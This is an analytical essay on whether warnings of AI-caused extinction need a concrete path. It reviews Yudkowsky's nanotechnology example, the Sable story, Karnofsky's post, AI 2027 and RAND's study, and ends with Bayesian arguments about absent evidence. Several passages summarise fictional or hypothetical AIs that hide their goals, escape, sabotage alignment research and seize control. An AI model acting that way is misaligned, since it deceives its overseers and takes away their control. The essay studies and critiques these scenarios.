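Yudkowsky made a much older prediction about nanotechnology in an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20. He noted that Drexler was giving 2013 as a rough date and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, quotes this passage and criticizes him for it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which argues that people shouldn't defer too much to Yudkowsky.

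The date in that sentence is for the arrival of nanotechnology, not the end of the world. But Yudkowsky also wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" and thought the technology could destroy the planet. So Garfinkel's summary is reasonable when it says Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive soon and cause extinction by default.

In January 1999, Yudkowsky also predicted on a mailing list that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive" and that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. A later forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes him as expecting "nanowar, before 2015" and giving humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving.

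He proposed building a superintelligence first. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. According to Garfinkel, this race was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares now campaign against superintelligence.

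Garfinkel admits that he chose unflattering examples and that it may be unfair to bring up something so old. He still thinks the example is informative, because Yudkowsky was again predicting near-term doom from a new technology with much more confidence than other people had. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared this to digging up someone's school essays. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another participant answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from your record. Yudkowsky has since made fun of the forecast, noting that the teenager who made it gave no probabilities.

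The missed date is weak evidence about the 2022 example. Yudkowsky was wrong in 1999 about how fast people would develop nanotechnology, but in 2022 he claimed only that something much smarter than people could develop it, and he gave no date. The old essay is better evidence of where the example came from, because he already believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone and did not yet believe this about AI. When he changed his mind about AI, he kept nanotechnology as the means of killing everyone, but with a misaligned AI using it instead of careless or malicious humans. That makes it less likely that he compared many possible examples and chose the best supported.

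The essay also makes the assumption that the later example depends on, which is that knowledge is all people lack to build nanotechnology. He wrote that with a time machine, a mere 100K of information from the future could give us nanotechnology "overnight". If so, a mind that can work out the knowledge will soon have the technology. titotal's account of ten fruitless months in a laboratory is a reason to doubt this assumption.

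### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares used a much longer example, the story of Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The story comes between the argument that superintelligence is dangerous and the proposals for stopping it. The publisher calls it "one possible extinction scenario". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, says the story comes with appropriate warnings that it is only an example and that nobody can know for sure. In a passage that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a real superintelligence to "the Aztecs facing down guns".

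In the story, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on all of its chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable develops its own aims and arranges for them to survive in the weaker version that Galvanic releases to the public. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights, set up a hidden Sable elsewhere, gather money and human helpers, and sabotage rival companies. Sable then releases an engineered disease that doesn't kill people immediately. Desperate for treatments, people give Sable enormous computing power and let AI take over much of the economy. Sable then makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs people. Humanity dies, either because Sable kills people directly or as a side effect of its industry.

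The Sable story works better as a minimum than the 2022 example for two reasons. Most of the takeover happens before Sable is fully superintelligent, so if the story is sound, even a weaker AI would be dangerous. The story also addresses the objection that an AI would depend on people. According to Alexander, Sable doesn't kill everyone early on because nobody would be left to maintain its data centers. It waits until it has either enough automated factories and robot workers or nanotechnology. The story would therefore still work if titotal's doubts about nanotechnology were right.

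However, a longer story has more steps that might fail. Sable has to hide its aims, escape, avoid discovery for a long time and predict how a frightened world will react to a disease. A critic who shows that one of these steps is impossible has refuted the story as written, although Sable might have found a way around the problem.

### What the reviewers objected to

The most direct criticism of the story is that it reads like science fiction. Alexander, who recommends the book, thinks a story about superintelligence should feel like *The Martian*, where everything seems normal given the technology, rather than *Star Wars*. He found Sable "unnecessarily dramatic", with its stolen cryptocurrency, its secret copy in North Korea and its devotees who think it is their boyfriend. Each twist gives readers another chance to decide the story sounds crazy. He prefers AI 2027, a scenario he helped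 write, in which companies gradually hand an AI control of the economy because it makes economic sense.

Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering skeptics from around 2005, who said that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. That would explain why their fictional AI, Sable, has to gain power through ingenious tricks. He thinks the only reasonable response to those skeptics now is "lol", because investors will compete to build factories for the first superintelligence.

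If he is right, people who ask for specifics can push a speaker toward a less believable answer. A story in which careless people give an AI everything it needs is probably more realistic, but a skeptic can reply that people would be more careful. The speaker can then describe an AI that defeats careful people, but that story depends on hacking, secret laboratories and exotic technology. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example has the same problem to a greater degree, since it requires almost no human mistakes and a great deal of unproven engineering.

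Alexander also objects to an invented "parallel scaling technique" that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips. He didn't think anything like it existed in 2025. He believes the authors included it so that one AI could suddenly turn dangerous, whereas he expects many competing AIs to improve over several years. If they think such a technique is likely, he wrote, they should have argued for it. An invented technique is acceptable in a story that shows only what could happen, but it can't support the much stronger claim in the book's title.

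Ball (2025) was harsher in *The end is nigh*, his review of the book for The Spectator. He called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and worse geopolitics, and said that its parables had the depth of a school play about road safety. He also found it vague, because he thought the authors showed how easily a very advanced AI could kill us but skipped "the route to such an AI", why safeguards would inevitably fail and why we would necessarily be killed. This is slightly unfair, since the Sable story shows one company's safeguards failing. But one story can't show that safeguards would *always* fail, and the book's title says that everyone dies, not that everyone might. In a favorable LessWrong review, also titled *Book Review*, the reviewer agreed with the authors but would add "probably" before "dies".

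Another reviewer, writing on an effective altruism forum, called the book vague and its argument completely abstract. The reviewer had hoped for an explanation of how an AI could kill everyone, and acknowledged that the authors provide one. The complaint was about the rest of the argument, especially the claim that AIs will end up with alien preferences however people train them. The authors compare AI training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that it hadn't selected for. The reviewer answered that people don't crave jet fuel, so evolved tastes are not as strange as the comparison requires.

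Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found parts of the Sable story plausible, though she teased the authors for including the "Yudkowsky classic" of molecular machines as strong as diamond. Her main objection is that they assume a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it very quickly, but spend only two sentences of the introduction on the idea. She argues that their claim that humanity gets only one chance depends on this assumption, because slower progress would let people learn from weaker AIs similar to the dangerous one. Responding to an earlier draft, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't need a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, and thinks that without one it is very hard to believe that doom is certain.

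A reviewer for Transformer, a publication about AI, praised the authors for explaining why it is futile to predict how a superintelligence might kill us, whereas skeptics usually object that the path is missing. The reviewer did find the prose smug and tortuous, and thought too many assumptions were thinly justified. In particular, the reviewer said the authors never satisfactorily explain why an AI with different goals would exterminate us, when people still keep monkeys around. A reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, so monkeys are not a very comforting example.

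Of these five critical reviewers, only Alexander and Ball make the path a major complaint, and both object mostly to its early stages, in which Sable becomes powerful and gets past its makers. None of the five argues that a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would be unable to. Two other reviewers, Kraus and Lee, come closer to that. Kraus thinks people could strengthen the barriers that Sable gets past, and Lee doubts that any mind can plan so far ahead in a complex world. With them, four of the seven reviewers object to the path.

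All five had just read a complete path, so they had no reason to ask for one, and we can't tell whether they would have found the book less convincing without it. But they still argued about how fast AI will improve, whether its goals will be hostile and what governments should do. A better story about Sable would answer few of those objections.

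## Describing the whole path

Yudkowsky and Soares offered the story of Sable as only one example of what might happen. Other people who warn about AI try to explain as fully as they can how it would kill everyone, in steps that an ordinary reader can follow and dispute. They mostly accept that nobody can predict a superintelligence's moves, but they think a detailed guess is still worth making.

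### Outnumbered by ordinary workers

Holden Karnofsky found that many people could imagine humans misusing AI but thought it comical that AI itself might go to war with us. He replied in 2022 with *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He expected to talk past anyone who didn't believe AI could win such a war, so he set aside why AIs would attack and asked only whether they would succeed. By "defeat" he meant that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

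Karnofsky assumed that each AI could do only what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer, whereas Bostrom and others had imagined an AI with abilities far beyond any person's. In Karnofsky's account, the danger came from the number of AIs. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the same computers can run many copies. Using Cotra's estimates, he calculated that the first company to build a human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money and rent more computers.

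In the rest of Karnofsky's path, the AIs behave well at first, because people would switch them off if they attacked too early. They recruit human allies, or hide their activity on a company's own machines, to acquire property and servers that people can't easily shut down. They then multiply, make money, and build or take over military equipment until they can win. He names only broad kinds of weapons.

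His argument relies on things human organizations already do: earn money, recruit people, break into computers and develop weapons. It doesn't need self-copying nanotechnology or a mind that can foresee how a whole society will react. It also avoids much of the dispute about whether intelligence brings power, because a side with more workers and more money has an advantage even if none of its members is a genius.

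The argument depends on the AIs acting together. Karnofsky acknowledges this, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues that rival companies and governments having their own AIs wouldn't help if the AIs on every side preferred each other to us. Copies of a single model might coordinate easily, but it is a much bigger assumption that AIs from competing companies would. He also grants that running on servers would make things harder for the AIs, since people could attack the few places where most of the servers are.

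Karnofsky thinks anyone who accepts all this should be worried even before hearing any argument about AIs' goals, because very few things could end civilization if they tried. That is a good reason to examine AIs' goals closely.

### Why AI 2027 has dates

Karnofsky's path has no dates or named events. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers included both in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a long story published in April 2025 that runs month by month from mid-2025. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Elsewhere on the site, the AI Futures Project says that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that very few people were using concrete stories to think about the subject.

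Kokotajlo and his co-writers knew the chess argument and partly agreed with it. They say that once the AIs in their story become more capable than the best humans in most fields, guessing the AIs' strategy is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They carried on with the story because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they simply said that the AI would find some way to win. They compare their work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is useful even though nobody can know how the war would go.

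The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw it away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. This forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI, and they say it gave them a better sense of the strategic situation.

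Their other reason was that readers could check the story later. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. By the team's account, he got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a tradeoff between detail and plausibility in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his co-writers aimed for the most plausible story they could tell in that much detail. Even the most plausible story of that length is unlikely to come true exactly as written.

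### How the story ends

A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to the labor of about 15 million people. But progress is only about 50 times faster than it would be without AI, because the copies share a limited supply of computers for their experiments.

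Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. Agent-5 gains influence by giving officials excellent advice. The writers didn't give it the power to talk anyone into anything because they expected readers to find that hard to believe. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The mixed results on AI persuasion therefore weaken this step less than they would weaken a story in which an AI secretly manipulates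 the public.

The American and Chinese AIs eventually make a secret deal and merge into one system. People are enjoying new medicines and enormous wealth, and they let it build factories and robots all over the world. In the version the AI Futures Project calls the race ending, the system decides in mid-2030 that the remaining humans are in its way. It kills almost everyone with a biological weapon, and drones kill the survivors.

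The story describes the killing in about three sentences. By then there is little doubt about who would win, because in the story December 2027, two and a half years before the deaths, was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of staying in control.

The AI Futures Project also describes a slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain returns to a design whose reasoning people can monitor. OpenBrain aligns a superintelligence, but only to a small committee, which gains power over everyone else. The project recommends neither ending.

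### What attention it got

The story reached far beyond the people who usually read about AI risk. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that millions have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. Bengio recommended it but cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball. When it came out, The New York Times interviewed Kokotajlo for a column, which The Star reprinted in Malaysia as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He predicted AIs that would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

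Some of the coverage presented a scenario as a firm prediction. Cityview (2025), a local paper in Iowa, told readers the report predicts that AI will soon outthink us and then kill us, and it quoted the passage about the attack in mid-2030. A vague warning can't be misreported in quite this way, because it has no date to quote.

### The trouble with a date

The team had never thought 2027 was more likely than not. At the launch, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the co-writers' median dates were later. He suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. In November 2025 the team added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been their *mode*, or single most likely year.

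A mode can be much earlier than a median. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

A story that always goes to the most likely next event also tends to unfold faster than events would on average. Imagine five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. If a writer always picks the more likely length, the story lasts two and a half years. The average is five and a half years, and if the stages are independent, the chance that all five take six months is only about 8%.

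Few readers will work through this when the year is in the title. Early in 2026, the press reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of the danger. The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity* summarizes one such report, in which he and his co-writers moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and suggested 2034 for superintelligence. They complained that the media had misrepresented them and, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, replied in January that they had never been confident AI would reach human level in 2027.

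The reply is accurate, since they had said so at the launch. But Kokotajlo had also told The New York Times "we predict" and named the end of 2027, so the misunderstanding wasn't entirely the reporters' fault.

The forecasts soon moved the other way. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will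 be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The main cause was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, the chance of this was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

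Anyone who took the winter's later dates as a refutation was therefore too hasty. The November forecast is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modeling. Forecasts that move by years in both directions within a single year are poor evidence for any exact date, but they strongly suggest that 2027 was a plausible guess.

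### Grading the early chapters

Critics also challenged individual steps, which they could do only because the story included them. The team had invited such criticism and graded its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

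The blog Second Thoughts replied that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The whole plot depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the team itself graded that speedup at only 17% of the prediction. A member of the team answered that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the predicted level. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence that research is going faster. METR's estimate, if right, is a much better answer to the objection.

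The August review, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimated that events overall were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. It judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter less so. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI companies into a single national effort, but the team saw no sign of this. The story also gave OpenBrain better security than Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have.

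Cowen had asked for something testable, as had Barnett and colleagues, and AI 2027 makes dozens of testable claims. But nearly everything tested so far concerns how fast AI improves and how companies and governments respond. The writers said the forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterward. Accurate predictions about revenue or coding are almost no evidence about whether an AI like Agent-4 would plot against its makers, so a reader could accept all the test results and still reject the scenario's ending.

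In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, an equally detailed story that is a recommendation instead of a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, an online discussion of the story, one commenter wondered who such pieces are for. The commenter wrote that politicians don't know or care what an "acausal trade" is, and that much of the story seemed too "out there" to persuade people like them. A short warning leaves out such details, so they can't put readers off.

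### RAND examines three routes

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, RAND researchers started with three known threats instead of a story about how an AI would come to power. They asked whether an AI could use each threat to kill everybody.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the work, explained the method in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. The researchers then tried to disprove it. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would not have counted as extinction, because 800,000 would survive.

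The three routes came out differently:

- **Nuclear war.** The team thought it unlikely that even an AI controlling the world's nuclear weapons could kill everyone with them.
- **Engineered disease.** ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the team considered this a bigger threat than the other two. They could not rule out extinction by this route, although it would be extremely difficult.
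- **Deliberate damage to the climate.** They thought this an unlikely route, but they didn't show that it was impossible.

The team also listed four things an AI would have to do on any route: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after people were gone. Vermeer concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thought people might build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

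Skeptics can accurately cite the study's finding that extinction would be very hard to bring about and would require four separate things to go wrong. People who warn about AI can just as accurately point out that the research team expected to find no extinction threat but could not exclude one. The study gave no probability that would favor either side, and "very hard" means little until we know how capable the AI is. The Sociable, for example, summarized the finding as AI being "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own, which leaves open what a much stronger AI could do.

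Vermeer's point about accidents applies only to the three routes, each of which involves an attack. Those who warn about superintelligence often describe a different scenario, in which people die as a side effect, as ants do when a road is built over them. The AI in that scenario never has to adopt extinction as a goal, so RAND's first requirement rules it out by assumption.

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the killing becomes easy once an AI has taken control. It argued that people in power have been able to kill populations with very simple technology. An AI that had permanently taken over would also be in no hurry, so survivors would have to hold out forever, rather than for a few years as they might after a war.

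This is a strong objection to treating RAND's study as a verdict on AI takeover. But it makes extinction look easy by assuming that the AI has already taken control, which is the step skeptics doubt most. It also doesn't show that nuclear weapons are deadlier than RAND found, so RAND's finding about them still holds for an AI that attacks before taking control.

### Taking power and killing everyone

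A full path has to explain how an AI gains power over people and how everyone then dies. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that detailed stories usually include little detail about the deaths. Among the main attempts to describe a full path, this is true of the stories but not of every kind of answer.

| Attempt | How the AI gains power | How everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A series of steps, without dates | Not described; people might be enslaved or contained instead |
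| AI 2027 | In great detail, over several years | About three sentences |
| The story of Sable | In detail | Briefly, by direct killing or as a side effect |
| Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example | Briefly, by inventing the technology | With the same technology, all at once |
| RAND | A list of abilities the AI would need | Three routes, examined one at a time |

All three accounts that follow an AI's rise step by step say little or nothing specific about the killing. Yudkowsky's example names the means of killing but only briefly covers how the AI gets it. RAND's study is also more specific about the killing, which takes up most of the study, and covers the takeover only in a list.

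AI 2027 and RAND's study therefore contradict each other much less than they seem to. By 2030 the AI in the story controls factories and armies of drones, has deceived nearly everyone for years, and can run its own power stations, so it has three of the four things on RAND's list. It arguably has the fourth as well, since it decides to remove people who are in its way. Someone could agree with RAND that an AI without these advantages would find it very hard to cause extinction, and still believe that the AI in the story would succeed.

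A scenario can reasonably describe the deaths briefly if the takeover is as complete as it is in AI 2027. A historian explaining why a besieged city fell would spend far more time on the siege than on what the army did once inside. Fear of misuse is also a much better reason to be vague about the killing than about lobbying, factories and committee votes.

Saying so little about *why* the AI kills everyone is less reasonable. AI 2027 spends pages on how Agent-4's goals form, but its reason for the killing is that people have become an impediment. An AI that already controls the world could presumably work around a few million people with little effort, and the story doesn't explain why it kills them instead. Explaining the motive wouldn't help a terrorist, so fear of misuse doesn't justify leaving it out.

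How much this matters depends on the listener. Karnofsky's post and AI 2027 offer plenty to examine for someone who doubts that an AI could ever gain power, but very little for someone who accepts the takeover and expects people to survive it. RAND's study is more useful to the second listener, although it covers only three routes and assumes that the AI wants everyone dead.

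## What a listener should infer when no path is given

Many people hear only a short warning about AI, with no story or study to explain how it would kill everyone. How much this omission should lower their confidence in the warning depends on how often people who are right would also leave out the explanation.

### The likelihood ratio

The blog post *Absence of Evidence* gives the basic rule that an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and evidence against the claim if it is less likely. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, somebody would probably have met one by now. The lack of sightings is therefore good evidence that there are none.

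The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change our confidence in the claim, and one with a ratio below 1 should lower it.

Suppose a listener gives a warning a 10% chance of being sound. Suppose also that speakers with a sound case decline to describe a path 60% of the time, and speakers without one decline 90% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 such speakers, 60 of the 100 with a sound case would decline, as would 810 of the other 900. Of the 870 who decline, 60 have a sound case, so hearing a speaker decline should lower the listener's probability from 10% to about 7%. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or two-thirds. If both groups declined equally often, the probability would stay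 at 10%.

By the same figures, 40 speakers with a sound case and 90 without one would describe a path, so a listener who hears one should put the chance of a sound case at about 31%. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule that possible changes in belief, weighted by their probability, must cancel out. Here, an 87% chance of a three-point fall balances a 13% chance of a 21-point rise. Anyone who thinks that describing a path would make a warning more believable must therefore accept that declining makes it less believable, if only slightly.

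Critics have to follow the rule too. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, and a virtuous life too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. A critic who dismisses one warning because it has no path, and the next because its path sounds like science fiction, may be making the same mistake. A critic can fairly reject a path because its steps are weak, but must then count a path with strong steps in the warning's favor.

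Other inputs give very different answers:

| Speakers with a sound case who decline | Speakers without one who decline | Chance of a sound case after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 60% | 90% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |

In the last row, a refusal makes the warning *more* believable. This can happen because a crank can easily invent a path, while a careful person may worry about getting it wrong. One AI researcher, asked online why there were so few concrete stories, said that any detailed story would look obviously wrong to some reader with the right background, and that people might use the mistake to undermine the whole view.

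### When silence means the worst

According to one economic theory, customers should assume the worst about any business that knows the quality of what it sells but doesn't disclose it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain why in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, using examples such as restaurants that have seen their own hygiene results. The best restaurants publish their results to stand out. The best of the remaining restaurants then have the same reason to publish, and so on, until only the worst restaurant has nothing to gain by publishing.

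The theory requires that the seller has the information and can easily prove it. People who warn about AI often don't meet these conditions. They may not know the path, they can't prove it would work, and they may think it dangerous to publish. Some speakers with a sound case will therefore not describe a path, so a listener shouldn't assume that a speaker who gives no path has a weak case.

Jin and colleagues also tested the theory in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and another player had to guess it. When the first player said nothing, the guessers tended to guess too high, and this continued over 45 rounds. They did better once the experimenters told them what fraction of players with each number had chosen to report. A listener who hears a warning about AI needs the same kind of information, but nobody has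 measured how often speakers decline to give a path when they have a sound case and when they don't.

### What each reply is worth

A speaker who says the path is unknowable gives a reason that would keep both kinds of speaker from describing one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The forum post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* makes a similar point about confessions. If guilty people hardly ever confess, the lack of a confession is hardly any evidence of innocence. Suppose 2% of guilty suspects and 0.1% of innocent ones confess. The likelihood ratio for not confessing is then 98/99.9, or about 0.98.

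This excuses the speaker only from naming the likeliest path, and only if the path really is unknowable. The listener has to judge separately whether it is.

Someone who calls the path an infohazard can let a trusted third party read it, and the listener can learn something from whether the speaker agrees to this. Suppose the listener's probability that the speaker has a sound case has already fallen to 7%. If speakers with a sound case would refuse a review 20% of the time and speakers without one 80% of the time, a second refusal lowers the probability to about 2%. Agreeing to a review would by itself raise it to about 23%, before the reviewer reads anything.

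Thorstad describes effective altruists who withheld details of a pandemic threat from him and also rejected his suggestion that they take their concerns to a leading health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation. One of them said they understood why he could not believe them. A cautious person might have good reasons to distrust the CIA, but it is harder to see why no reviewer would be acceptable.

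A listener who isn't given a path can still use public evidence. In a 2023 post, Thorstad examined the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Without the withheld details, he began by collecting biosecurity and public health experts' reasons for doubting that the risk was so high. This approach is sensible, though experts can't rule out a secret scenario they haven't seen.

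When a speaker's example fails, the case loses only the support that the example provided. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, with 4 points for nanotechnology and 6 for other methods. If nanotechnology turns out to be impossible, the probability falls to about 6%. It falls by less if the AI would have switched to another method, and by more if the failure makes the listener doubt the speaker's judgment in general.

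### When many people have looked

Failing to find any path is stronger evidence against the risk if people have searched hard. Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that failing to find a good argument for a claim can lower its probability. They assume that you don't know how many good arguments exist, and that if there are more, the claim is more likely to be true and you are more likely to find one.

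They also assume that if you knew how many good arguments exist, your own failure to find one would not be further evidence about the claim. This matters because several people have published paths. A listener who has read Karnofsky's post or AI 2027 should judge the warning mostly by how good those arguments are, and hardly at all by whether Coxon included a path in his resignation post.

Eva and Hartmann point out that if the lack of a detailed path to catastrophe counts against the warning, then the lack of a detailed account of how people would control a superintelligence also counts against the reassurance. They say that someone who considers only one of these gaps is usually guilty of "selective epistemic vision".

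The claim that people will stay in control of something much smarter than themselves needs support too, because it predicts that particular safeguards will work. The philosopher N. R. Hanson thought that some claims need no supporting argument. His example was the claim that there are no green goblins, where he wrote that having no reason to believe in them is enough. That claim doesn't depend on any safeguard working. Narayanan and Kapoor, to their credit, try to support the claim about control with their list of audits, circuit breakers and access limits.

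### Extraordinary claims

Neil Chilson's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Reason, 2026), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins by calling their thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen has used the same maxim. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Andreessen's argument into premises, including one he leaves unstated, that the claim about AI is extraordinary.

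*Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the maxim, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized in 1979, back to Pierre-Simon Laplace and David Hume. Laplace imagined an urn with a million balls, only one of them black. Suppose someone draws a ball and a witness says it was black. The witness says "black" 99% of the time when the ball is black and 1% of the time when it is white. The likelihood ratio is 99, which is strong evidence, but the chance that the ball was black is still only about 1 in 10,000. For that chance to reach 50%, the ratio would have to be about a million.

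In this version of the maxim, an extraordinary claim is one with a very low *prior probability*, meaning its probability before the new evidence arrives. Such a claim needs more evidence in total, but that evidence need not include a path. Experiments on AIs' goals would also count.

Listeners often fail to separate their own inability to see how AI would kill everyone from a speaker's refusal to say how. Some already think extinction is unlikely because they can't see how it would happen. If they lower their estimate again because a speaker hasn't told them, they may be counting the same missing explanation twice. The refusal should change their estimate only to the extent that they had expected this speaker to provide one.

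Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument in response to another review of the book. He said that a lack of proof is a fact about the list of arguments for an idea, and that a person who still doesn't believe the idea should say "my prior is low". One reader replied that if a foremost expert writes a whole book without giving convincing evidence, that does count against the idea. Harms agreed that weak evidence counts against a claim if we would expect strong evidence to be available were the claim true. The reader is right that such a book is some evidence against the idea, because an expert is more likely than a passer-by to have found a good argument if one exists.

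Deming, following Hume, calls a claim extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence about exactly the same thing contradicts it. Ten million falling stones are no evidence that an airplane can't fly, because stones don't have engines or wings. By this definition, extinction by AI would clearly not be an extraordinary claim, since nobody has ever built a superintelligence and seen humanity survive it.

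That test is too generous. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007), a blog post defending the maxim, bases it on centuries of scientific knowledge, and general knowledge can make a new claim unlikely even if nobody has tested it. Humanity has survived every danger so far, and people who predict the end of the world have a terrible record. These are good reasons to start with a fairly low probability. But none of the past dangers was a rival smarter than people, so a prior as low as the black ball's would be hard to defend.

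Most of Chilson's own objections have little to do with a missing path. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume their conclusion by defining intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it. He writes that Google Maps predicts commute times but can't clear traffic. He also wrote that language models can't act in the world, and that the agents built on them use traditional, interpretable techniques to plan and act. This is not very reassuring after agents hacked Hugging Face later in 2026, although the hack doesn't show that a superintelligence could steer a whole society.

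### Scurvy and cold fusion

Scientists have sometimes been right to accept an effect long before anyone could explain it. In 1747 James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, tested six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, giving each treatment to two men. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind couldn't correctly explain why, and chemists didn't identify vitamin C until the early 1930s. But the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice throughout the fleet in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

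The navy still suffered from not knowing why lemons prevented scurvy. In the 19th century it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on an Arctic expedition in 1875. Evidence that something works may be enough to act on, even if it doesn't show which substitutes will work.

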